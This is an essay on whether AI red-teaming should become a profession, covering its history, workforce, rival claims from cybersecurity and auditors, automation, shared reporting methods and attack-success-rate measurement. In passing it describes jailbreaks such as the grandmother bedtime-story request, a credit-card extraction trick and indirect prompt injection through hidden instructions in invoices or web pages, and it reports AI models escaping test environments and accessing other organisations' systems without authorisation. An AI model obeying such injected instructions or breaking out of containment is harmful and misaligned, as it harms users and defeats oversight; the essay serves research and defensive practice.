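# Making AI red-teaming a profession: conferences, shared methods and the limits set by non-disclosure agreements

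## What AI red-teaming is and how the proposal for a shared profession arose

AI red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find flaws in an AI system. The developer can then repair the flaws, or at least plan for them, before someone else exploits them. Red-teamers work for rival AI companies, contractors, government institutes and universities, or independently for prize money. Many sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid them to reveal specified information, so what one team learns often stays with that team. Since 2020 researchers have proposed a community of professional red-teamers from different companies that would publish good practice and meet to study cases.

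In a harmless example from DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, 21-year-old student Kennedy Mays set out in August 2023 to make a language model get a sum wrong. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Trick AI With ‘Bad Math’ to Expose Flaws and Biases* (2023), she first got the model to give 21 as the sum of 9 and 10 as part of an "inside joke" between them. Several prompts later, it gave the wrong sum without any qualification.

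Testers use the term "jailbreak" for an input or technique that gets a model past its safeguards against harmful output. In an early example from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the user asks for bomb-making instructions as a bedtime story of the kind a grandmother used to tell.

How much a flaw matters depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and skill, and for what purpose. In a survey of 23 red-teaming resources and related tools, CSET contrasts two dangers from the same AI office assistant. An outsider might trick the assistant into emailing confidential information, or the assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own while a well-meaning employee was using it. A tool built for the first danger can mislead a team worried about the second.

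### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the term to the US military and the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises. Either way, some members of one's own side played the opponent and looked for weak points in the defence.

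Two branches grew from this. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified computer systems as an intruder would. Computer security firms later sold this as a service, adding break-ins at buildings and deception of staff. The other branch concerned planning more than machines. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, as Majumdar and colleagues recount. Both meanings are still in use, and they support different answers in the current dispute over what AI red-teaming should cover.

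Red-teaming was extended to AI in the late 2010s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology, observed that systematic stress-testing of real-world AI systems had "only just begun". Microsoft dates its AI red team to 2018, while CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) dates it to 2019. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, told CSO Online about a running joke that everyone in the field would fit on a 14-foot catamaran.

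More people took up AI red-teaming after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year DEF CON hosted what was then the largest public red-teaming exercise, and in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of models that posed serious national risks to share their red-team results. The US government has since rescinded the order. Standards did not keep pace with demand. After the 2023 exercise, CyberScoop, a security news site, described the discipline as "essentially undefined and with few standards".

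### Who does the testing

Large developers have their own red teams. Microsoft's had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees on such teams have secure jobs and usually understand how the models work, but that they may be unable to refuse an assignment and that an NDA can stop them from raising concerns publicly.

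Developers also bring in outsiders. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI sought help from more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the branch of technology companies that deals with abuse. Gillespie and colleagues observe that such partnerships often compensate outsiders with prestige, job prospects or free use of the model. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance joins 18 universities on six continents, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, presented the alliance as a way to draw on regional experts. Anthropic's researchers once enlisted several hundred low-paid, untrained crowdworkers and told them to make the AI behave badly.

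Third-party evaluators, such as Apollo Research, are independent organisations that test developers' models. Some public discussion between specialists from different organisations already takes place. In March 2025, CSET hosted one such discussion between Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and red-teaming specialists from Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, open the work to even more people. Twitter offered one in July 2021 for biases in its image-cropping algorithm. The security company Gray Swan runs a related contest, the online Arena, where anyone may compete to break models for prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the October 2026 round, with Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. The best performer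 on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for the leading laboratories, sometimes on models without safeguards. It vets participants in these arenas and has them sign NDAs, so the same person can do much the same work publicly in one contest and confidentially in another.

Public events are the most open setting. At DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people red-teamed eight chatbots, and the organisers had lowered the technical barriers enough for children to take part. Ben Bowman, a cybersecurity student who took part, told the public radio station WRVO (2023) that he got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number by telling it that his name was the credit card number on file and then asking it what his name was.

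Programs now do some of this work too, generating attacks and scoring the replies at a scale no human team could match. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that automation makes tests broader and easier to repeat, but that many of the methods are tuned to narrow benchmarks instead of realistic threat models. Automation also makes it harder to say what counts as red-teaming, because a fixed set of automated attacks looks much like an ordinary safety benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses this problem.

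### The dispute over scope

Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming began as critical thinking about a whole undertaking, and that AI companies have reduced it to a search for bad outputs from a finished model. They want red-teaming to happen at two levels. Micro-level red-teaming would still probe the model, while macro-level red-teaming would follow the system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For example, the team would ask at inception whether the problem needs AI, and at retirement what sensitive data remains in the backups. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the field of use would work with the engineers.

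*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also describes current practice as narrow, covering risks that are easy to measure, match regulatory requirements or have caused public controversy. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds gaps in both AI and cyber red-teaming. AI red teams tend to ignore the ordinary software around a model, and a systematic literature review found no paper recording a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* proposes treating AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming, so that each group adopts the other's strengths.

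There are reasons to keep red-teaming narrow, though. CSET (2025), summarising a December 2024 workshop with participants from academia, government and industry, noted that testers have limited time and that testing one model in isolation is a sensible use of it, even though many worrying harms arise only when the model is connected to other services. A narrow task is also easier to define and count, which is why *Comparison requires valid measurement* confines its detailed discussion to jailbreaking. Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to probabilistic systems.

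Practice has since moved somewhat in their direction. Gray Swan's 2026 contest concerns AI agents, systems that browse the web and take actions for a user. Testers attack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or forum post that it will come across, so they have to think about the model's surroundings. But this is still far from asking, before an agent is built, whether anyone should build it.

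Most participants in the CSET workshop considered adversarial methods part of the definition of red-teaming, but some red-teamers and researchers hold that safety testing need not imitate an attacker. Their view has precedent in the definition used by Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams. It includes "simulations, vulnerability probes, and alternative analysis", as quoted in a 2017 review from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls AI red-teaming a new discipline that "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Anyone setting up a professional body for AI red-teamers would have to decide which kinds of work qualify someone for membership.

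### The proposal of 2020 and its sequel

The idea of pooling what red teams learn is older than the present boom. An appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed open questions about red-teaming, including who should be responsible for the exercises and what skills they require. Another was how to share one organisation's lessons with others that might be open to similar attacks, without giving the methods to bad actors.

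Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examined how outsiders could check what developers claim about their systems, and recommended ten mechanisms, including red-team exercises. Its 59 authors came from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks. They wrote that developers often failed to anticipate the risks of what they built, and that few had expertise in threat modelling or in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems.

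Brundage and colleagues thought in-house teams were valuable for any organisation that could afford one, since AI systems differ so much in their properties and risks. Alongside these teams, they suggested experimenting with "a community of AI red teaming professionals" from different organisations and backgrounds, which would focus on a part of AI that was fairly well defined and relevant to several organisations. The community might publish best practices, analyse particular cases together, organise workshops on emerging issues, and argue for policies that would make red-teaming more effective.

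They expected three benefits. Members would come to know the AI field broadly, so they could recognise attacks that work against many systems and make periodic recommendations to organisations outside the community. Developers would share the cost, so smaller ones could get better testing than they could afford alone. Closer collaboration could also make it easier to exchange information about security incidents. They had a precedent for this in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real intruders use against computer systems.

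The proposal left open what the group's scope should be and how it would handle proprietary information. It acknowledged that the answers depend on each other. In a fiercely competitive field such as autonomous vehicles, several companies would gain from pooling their insights, but they also have the most intellectual property to protect. The proposal was tentative even about its own examples of possible scope. Developers of language models had coordinated to some degree in 2019 over the risks of their systems. Researchers in adversarial machine learning already shared a good deal, but that field might be too broad for one shared team.

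The proposal was tentative in other ways. Brundage and colleagues formally recommended only that organisations run red-team exercises and share best practices and tools. They also suggested shared outlets for non-proprietary information, as an alternative or supplement to joint red-teaming. For confidential incident reports, they imagined a neutral third party that would sign an NDA with each organisation, collect its reports and remove identifying details. The NDAs would help information spread, because a company that trusted the contract would have less reason to withhold its reports.

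In December 2021 a smaller group returned to the idea in *Science* with *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). They reported that AI red teams existed mostly inside large industry and government laboratories, with some activity in universities and consultancies. Exchange of experience between organisations was "not currently commonplace", although they saw a growing trend towards publishing threat models. They described the future community as a natural extension of the cybersecurity red-team community that would need new kinds of expertise. They also suggested that an independent third party could do the red-teaming, partly to ease antitrust concerns.

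Calls for more exchange have continued since the original proposal. Participants from every background at CSET's 2024 workshop wanted more openness about testing, but accepted that companies have proprietary and security reasons to withhold details. The newsletter essay *Red-teaming* argues for exchange from a practitioner's view, because other people have probably already solved some of the problems that delay red-teamers, such as export controls and access to tools.

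### Four premises behind the proposal

The four premises below reconstruct the case for a shared profession, which neither the 2020 report nor the 2021 article sets out as a formal argument. They come from the benefits the two groups expected and the difficulties they raised, and the case needs all four.

1. Red teams lack knowledge that other teams have. If every team already knew what the rest knew, a community could still split costs, but it would have little to teach its members.
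2. That knowledge can take a form that others can use. A published guide, a worked case or a workshop has to improve the testing of someone who was not there when the original team found the flaw.
3. Red-teamers can pass the knowledge on without revealing what must stay secret, whether the secret belongs to a developer or consists of a working attack.
4. Pooling helps testers more than it helps attackers, and the gain outweighs any loss from testers coming to use the same methods.

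## What would make AI red-teaming a profession

The four premises concern what red-teamers know and whether they can pass it on. Members of a profession also make a living from their knowledge, train newcomers in it, answer to one another for how they use it, and persuade outsiders to leave certain work to them. By late 2026 many people earned money from AI red-teaming, but they had little collective control over who did it or how.

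### What sociologists mean by a profession

The best-known account of how occupations become professions is Wilensky's *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), which examined the history of 18 occupations and found a typical sequence. People start doing the work full time, then set up training schools, found an association, campaign for legal protection and adopt a formal code of ethics. Researchers still use this sequence, even for occupations far from medicine and law. *Can Professionalization Alleviate Job Burnout in Construction Workers in China?* draws on it, for example.

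Wilensky disliked how readily people called an occupation professional because its work had become specialised or because someone issued a certificate for it. He thought the older marks of independent expertise and a commitment to serve mattered more. In *Fighting the Enemy Within?*, Trappenburg and Noordegraaf explain that outsiders cannot easily judge a doctor's competence, so they leave that judgement to other doctors, and they accept this because they trust doctors to put patients first. Doctors thus gain autonomy through both their knowledge and their service. Social work, nursing and teaching never acquired as much status, and sociologists often call them semi-professions.

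Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thought such accounts paid too much attention to how an occupation organises itself and too little to its work. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), a comparison of American and English lawyers, he argued that competition for work determines the history of professions, an argument he extended in his book *The System of Professions* (1988). According to a review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, one profession may seize work from another, as happened between psychotherapists and the clergy, or the two may negotiate a division, as lawyers and accountants did. For Abbott, an occupation is a profession only if it can use abstract knowledge to claim new areas of work. Being able to break one particular chatbot is a skill, but the sort of knowledge Abbott had in mind is an understanding of why a whole family of attacks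 works, which a red-teamer can apply to a new kind of system.

AI red-teaming already has job titles, a community of practice and a market in certificates, but none of these is enough to make it a profession. An employer can give anyone a job title. A community of practice, a group of people who do similar work and learn from one another, can thrive without deciding who belongs or disciplining anyone. Certificate sellers attest that buyers have some skill, but employers can ignore the certificates, and the holders have no joint say over the work.

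### Who does the work and on what terms

Microsoft and other large developers employ teams of full-time AI red-teamers, but many other people do the work alongside something else. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harm to users or did closely related work. Seven had red-teaming as their job, five of them inside technology companies and two at firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, three were engineers who doubled as red-teamers, one was a product manager and one was an expert in risk management. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues found them through social networks and personal referrals, so these proportions cannot be generalised to the whole workforce. The interviews are more useful for their detailed accounts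 of what happens to red-teamers inside organisations.

Those accounts show that red-teamers had little autonomy. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the developers had built the software, when any serious finding would mean expensive rework. One tester's team got into weather-prediction software through a back door and paused the sensors linked to its AI component. Managers had earlier liked the team's fabricated disaster reports and thought they might work as social media promotion, but the managers eventually became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

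Other testers had no real choice of what to look for. A government project invited the risk-management expert to test its chatbot. The expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. This is a legitimate compliance check, but whoever compiled the list had already made most of the judgements a professional would expect to make.

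Wilensky also analysed the attitudes of 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, and concluded that bureaucracy may weaken the commitment to serve more than it threatens autonomy. In the Chinese interviews, employers appear to threaten both. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the worst in its industry on AI safety, but was content to be second worst because regulators would then leave it alone. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were protecting, the answers ranged from people who are easily misled, to teenagers, to "only consumers" of the company's own platform. Doctors meet their patients, but red-teamers usually work for a developer and protect people they will never meet, which makes a commitment to serve harder to define and easier for an employer to override.

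Status is also a problem. Wilensky observed that professionals pass the less rewarding parts of their work to people with less training, as doctors do to nurses and nurses to aides. Some companies treat red-teaming as this kind of work. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The engineer at the online retailer said managers gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after male colleagues complained of its effects or left. She was one of only two women in the sample, so this finding rests on very few accounts.

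Gillespie and colleagues are concerned about how the work affects the people who do it. Their essay has no sample of its own and relies on research into content moderators, who screen posts for social media platforms. A red-teamer may have to imagine being a harasser or a sex trafficker, devise a plan such a person might follow, and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethical code. Moderators coped better with support from others in the same job, but NDAs have often kept workers from speaking about their conditions. A community of red-teamers could therefore help its members even if they exchanged no technical secrets. Informal groups of this kind have already formed on social networks. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2023 study of them by Inie, Stray and Derczynski, *Summon a demon and bind it*, which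 used grounded theory, a method that develops concepts from the evidence instead of testing a theory chosen in advance.

### Training, association, law and ethics

AI red-teaming has made less progress on Wilensky's later steps. People can take courses and buy certificates, but they need neither to find work. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer, and many of the people in the Chinese study had learned on the job within a year. This openness has advantages, but it leaves employers with no common standard for telling a good red-teamer from a poor one.

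No association decides who may call themselves an AI red-teamer or has the power to expel them. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a one-day workshop of 20 to 30 academics and practitioners, which its organisers hoped would lead to a lasting research network. They included the founder of Microsoft's AI red team, the leader of OpenAI's red-teaming work, sociologists and specialists in mental health. One reason they gave for meeting was that NDAs often prevent researchers from seeing how red-teaming is done. The network would study and support red-teamers, but not govern them.

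The lack of an association causes practical problems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes how researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this, although a warning helps only if the company acts on it.

Legal protection, in Wilensky's sense, means that the law reserves a title or a kind of work for qualified people. The usage policies of leading AI companies often lack a more basic protection for people who test their models in good faith, so an independent tester may break a company's terms simply by doing the job.

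Cybersecurity offers a partial model for a code of ethics. Before a test, a cyber red team and its client agree on rules of engagement, which state what the team may attack, what it must leave alone, and when it may publish. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* finds that AI red teams often work without such rules. A code for AI red-teamers would have to go beyond these rules to cover cases like the weather software. If a manager orders a team to stop just as it finds something serious, the team needs to know whether it has a duty to report the finding to anyone else.

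### The rival claim from cybersecurity

In Abbott's terms, the most obvious competitor for this work is cyber red-teaming, an older profession or near-profession. The main evidence about how the two differ comes from the systematic review that *From Firewalls to Frontiers* relies on. The reviewers recorded which stages of a test each paper described, covering 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers included an attack on an AI component, which no cyber paper did. But none of the AI papers reported the agreements that come before a test, a scan of the system for weak points, an analysis of the vulnerabilities found, or an attack on the ordinary software.

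The striking contrast is in what the two groups publish. A company's red team may scan a system thoroughly and publish nothing about it, and an academic who attacks a public model has no client with whom to negotiate rules. The figures are good evidence that the two groups write for separate audiences, but weaker evidence about their skills.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* uses the review to argue that AI red-teaming should merge with cyber red-teaming. A real attacker takes the easiest route into a system, whether through the model or the software around it. Cyber red-teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices, each of which was once new. It also has tools, procedures and a culture of reporting that AI red-teamers would otherwise spend years rebuilding.

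Opponents reply that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software. They want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and bug bounties with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI red-teaming while it is still changing quickly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* rejects this view but supplies some of the best evidence for it. Programmers can often repair ordinary vulnerabilities with a small change to the code, whereas researchers have studied some weaknesses of image classifiers for over a decade with little progress. Cyber red teams mainly consider harm to the organisation that owns the system, while AI red teams may also have to consider whether a system could harm a user's mental health, help with weapons, or act against its developer's intentions.

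*From Firewalls to Frontiers* suggests consulting psychologists, chemists or virologists about these wider harms. That seems right, but it suggests that a cyber red team with a little AI training could not cover the whole field. A negotiated division of the work looks more plausible than a complete takeover by cyber red-teamers. They have a strong claim to testing AI agents that handle passwords, files and payments, because the agent is one part of a larger computer system. Their claim to testing whether a chatbot's advice would harm someone with an eating disorder is much weaker.

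### Auditors and the new audit duties

AI red-teamers also face competition from auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditors as independent outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information about the developers of the most capable systems. They would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

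Red-teamers may contribute to an audit, but red-teaming and auditing have different goals. A red-teamer tries to make a system fail. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the system is safe. An auditor must reach a conclusion that customers, insurers or regulators can rely on, which requires a standard to judge by and a way to state how confident the conclusion is. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from the best of current practice to a level, not yet feasible, at which the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Some audit work, such as interviewing staff or reading governance records, involves no attacks. Auditors must also be independent, so a developer's own red-teamers could not audit that developer.

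Governments and companies have recently created demand for auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

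Once a company has to hire an auditor, somebody has to decide who qualifies as one. Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities. They also want a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, similar to the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. If governments adopted these ideas, AI auditors would gain entry standards, discipline and legal standing within a few years, whereas the older professions Wilensky described acquired these in stages.

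The same change might give red-teamers more work but no recognition of their own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditing organisation that lacks some of the necessary expertise could subcontract or form a consortium, and red-teamers would fit easily as subcontractors. The new internal safety teams may also hire them, but red-teamers already have jobs. An endorsement for adversarial testing within the auditors' scheme would give them some recognition, but it would also let auditors define what good red-teaming is.

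Auditors may take over part of the role that the 2020 proposal set out for a community of red-teamers. Because auditors would work with several developers, Brundage and colleagues expect them to notice patterns and spread good practice between companies. They would have to do so within their confidentiality agreements, since under the same proposal a company would show some material only to part of an audit team, on its premises and under a restrictive NDA.

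### Automation

If programs can do red-teaming, there may be little point in organising the people who do it now. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short commentary on his earlier article, held that a profession needs knowledge that is neither so vague that everyone has it nor so specific that it is "easily programmed". Much red-teaming looks that specific, since the tester writes many versions of a prompt, sends them and scores the replies. Abbott's history of librarians describes how cataloguing, once an esoteric practice, sank to a lower, clerical grade of the profession after librarians codified it. The shared method that reformers want for red-teaming might have the same effect.

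The testers in China were not worried about this. Of the 15 whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in the main part of their study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. However, one tester had begun using ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many convincing variants, and his whole team adopted the method. Models have improved a great deal since those interviews, so the testers' distrust is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

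More recent evidence still shows a role for human testers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* found that many automated methods have narrow aims, so testers still have to pursue the realistic threats. The developers that sponsor Gray Swan's contest presumably expect human attackers to find what their own programs would miss. One researcher in the Chinese study pointed out that automated tools need experts from different fields to supply the first examples and principles.

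Gillespie and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully automate judgements about contentious and shifting topics. They add that automation can hide the people who still do the work and divert money from their care. Their doubt is persuasive for questions such as whether a joke demeans a religious group, but less so for whether an agent has leaked a password, which a program can check. Even with automation, people will probably still have to decide which threats matter, judge disputed harms and answer for the result. These tasks call for the mixture of book learning and supervised practice that Wilensky considered the best basis for a profession, although they may require far fewer people than red-teaming employs today.

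### Hobbyists and affected communities

A profession would exclude some of the people who have helped AI red-teaming at DEF CON and in Gray Swan's public contests. Gillespie and colleagues cite the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, who argues that tests concerning race, gender or politics need people from diverse backgrounds. Early social media companies relied on their own engineers to recognise harmful posts, and often underestimated the harm women and minorities faced. Wilensky recalled that the sociologist C. Wright Mills thought the knowledge of established professions was often mystification that served a monopoly.

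But the present arrangement already excludes many of these people. Ren and colleagues found that testers seldom used research on actual users and tended to guess what users would do. Consulting experts did not always solve the problem. One company asked psychologists to advise on an AI therapy service, but learned from users that they were often confused or dissatisfied when a standard psychological questionnaire came from a machine.

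A professional body could protect a title, or set entry standards for confidential assignments, and still leave public contests open to everyone. It could also adopt a rule that Wilensky found in established professions, which requires practitioners to recognise the limits of their competence and refer clients to someone better qualified. For a red-teamer, that person might be a refugee or a teenager. A code could also require payment for such help. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative, and unpaid events make this more likely. Founding a profession would not guarantee any of these rules, so affected groups would need a voice in writing them.

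### A field too young to fix its boundaries

Cybersecurity faced the question of whether to become a profession when it was much older than AI red-teaming is now. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) concluded that the field was too young and varied to treat as a single profession, and its technologies and threats were changing too fast. By the time experts had agreed on a standard, the skills it covered might be out of date. A standard might also discourage workers from learning anything beyond it, and a certificate could give employers false certainty about who was best for a job. New barriers to entry would do further harm while employers were short of staff.

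The council set two conditions for professionalising an occupation. The occupation should have stable skills, roles and boundaries, with clear career ladders and agreed ethical standards. There should also be credible evidence of a deficiency in its workforce, such as missing skills or doubts about accountability. AI red-teaming probably has such a deficiency, because standards are missing and testers are under pressure to be lenient. But it is plainly not stable enough, because red-teamers still disagree about whether their work must imitate an attacker, and their main target has moved from chatbots to agents within a few years.

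This argument is strong against compulsory licences but much weaker against a voluntary association. The National Research Council itself thought it might be effective to encourage professional measures without requiring them, and to proceed one occupation at a time instead of waiting for the whole field to settle. The 2020 proposal was similarly modest in scope. An association could reasonably start today with attacks on agents through hidden instructions, because several rival developers already pay people to find them. It could then widen its membership as other methods became more settled.

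## What a shared method could contain

An association that focused first on attacks against AI agents would have to decide which parts of its members' work to standardise. For example, a company might use an AI agent to read and pay incoming invoices. A red-teamer could hide an instruction in an invoice to see whether the agent will send money to the wrong account. Even this small test has seven layers of method, and some are much safer to share than others.

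| Layer | In the invoice test | Who could safely see it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The name for this kind of attack, "indirect prompt injection" | Anyone |
| Threat model | A thief who can send invoices but cannot log in | Anyone, without the client's details |
| Test procedure | Fifty invoices, ten attempts with each, on a copy of the payment system that holds no money | Anyone |
| Scoring | An attempt succeeds only if the agent orders the payment | Anyone |
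| Report format | The headings under which every team reports | Anyone, though a completed report may be confidential |
| Class of technique | Instructions disguised as a note from the accounts department | Other testers, and the public once defences exist |
| Exact prompt | The wording that worked | The developer and a few trusted testers |

The right-hand column is only a default, and a contract or an unusually dangerous subject could narrow it.

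### What teams already share

Vocabulary is the easiest part of a method to share. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common web security flaws, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models and another for AI agents. HackerOne's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* describes how the bug-bounty company classifies findings by both lists, with categories such as the abuse of an agent's tools. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on its ATT&CK catalogue. Some testing software now builds in such classifications. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), for example, describes a platform with severity classes and a compliance mapping. With common labels, two teams can tell that they have found the same kind of flaw without revealing how they found it. But a label does not show how often an attack works or how much damage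 it could do.

Companies can also share threat models, at least in outline. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) published the ontology, or set of categories, that Microsoft's red team uses to model threats, along with eight lessons from testing the company's products. The categories alone reveal less than a completed threat model, which might describe an unannounced product.

The case for sharing test procedures became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the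 systems of three organisations. Anyone who tests a capable agent needs to contain it, and a containment checklist would be of little use to someone attacking a chatbot.

Techniques and prompts are harder to share. Canada's AI safety institute addressed them in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government's industry department, ISED. The paper distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer. It recommends that evaluators describe their work to the public as fully as they safely can, but send jailbreak methods only to trustworthy parties with an established role in making AI safer, such as developers and government institutes. Its examples don't include an association of red-teamers, so an association would have to earn that standing before its members could expect to exchange techniques under such a rule.

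Researchers are often more open than this. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked several models with a published technique in which one model repeatedly refines its attacks on another. They named the technique and explained how they used it, but chose to share the raw attacks only with researchers and affected developers who ask. This seems sensible when a technique is already public. It does not help with a new technique, because even a general description might let a skilled attacker reconstruct it.

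### From divergent practice to partial agreement

A few years ago, red-teamers had few methods in common. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 event at DEF CON. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Some looked for specific dangers to national security, but more asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour in general.

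Reporting varied just as much. Organisers published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases, and in one of those they released all 38,961 attacks. They usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on experts. Six cases found through public reports cannot represent the whole industry, and companies may have had better methods they kept private. Still, an outsider could not have learned a standard way of working from what the organisers published.

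Feffer and colleagues responded with a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover, for instance, which version of the model the team is testing, whether the testers have the resources a real adversary would have, and why the organisers are withholding any details. Organisers have to explain their choices but are free to make their own. But in December 2024, participants in CSET's workshop acknowledged that red-teaming still had no best practices.

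By late 2026, governments and others had published a good deal of guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government AI institutes has completed its first best-practice document, which covers topics including comparability between evaluations. The network wrote it for third-party evaluators in general, though, and red-teamers have needs of their own.

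The best evidence of those needs comes from a study presented at DEF CON 34 in 2026. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, interviewed 17 AI red-teaming practitioners about how they test and what they report. The organisation they worked in and the threat model did most to shape their exercises. Because the work depends so heavily on context and is largely qualitative, their reports were inconsistent and often lacked the information others would need to improve the field. Even so, the practitioners agreed on four things that a report should contain:

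1. the threat model
2. details of the method
3. the harms that testers elicited
4. information that someone can act on to reduce the problem.

For the invoice test, a report might state that the attacker could only send invoices, that the team made ten attempts with each, and that the agent ordered payments to an unknown account. It might also recommend that a person approve the first payment to any new account. A company could publish most of this without including any of the malicious invoices.

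Seventeen people are too few to represent the whole occupation. Their agreement shows what practitioners find useful, but not whether such reports lead to safer systems. The list is still a good starting point for an association because it is short and comes from people who do the work.

### Why success rates from different teams seldom compare

Many reports give an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, or of attempted goals that are achieved, under stated rules. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as instructions for making a phishing website. The rate can differ greatly depending on whether a team counts attempts or goals.

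Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working on each attempt, and attempts are independent. A team that tries once for each of many goals will report a success rate of about 2%. A team that tries 100 times for each goal, and counts the goal as met if any attempt works, will report about 87%, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Someone who saw only the two figures might conclude that the second team had a far better attack or a far weaker model, although both teams used the same attack on the same model.

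*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published comparison of this kind, in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. For the first method, they sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a program to pick the most promising. For the rival, they spent 500 steps refining a string of characters to add to the request, but then took only one response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one in 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

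*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, also reports a test with no jailbreak. A Llama 2 model received each plain request 50 times, with the randomness of its replies set high, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who announces a sophisticated new jailbreak should first show that it beats simple repetition.

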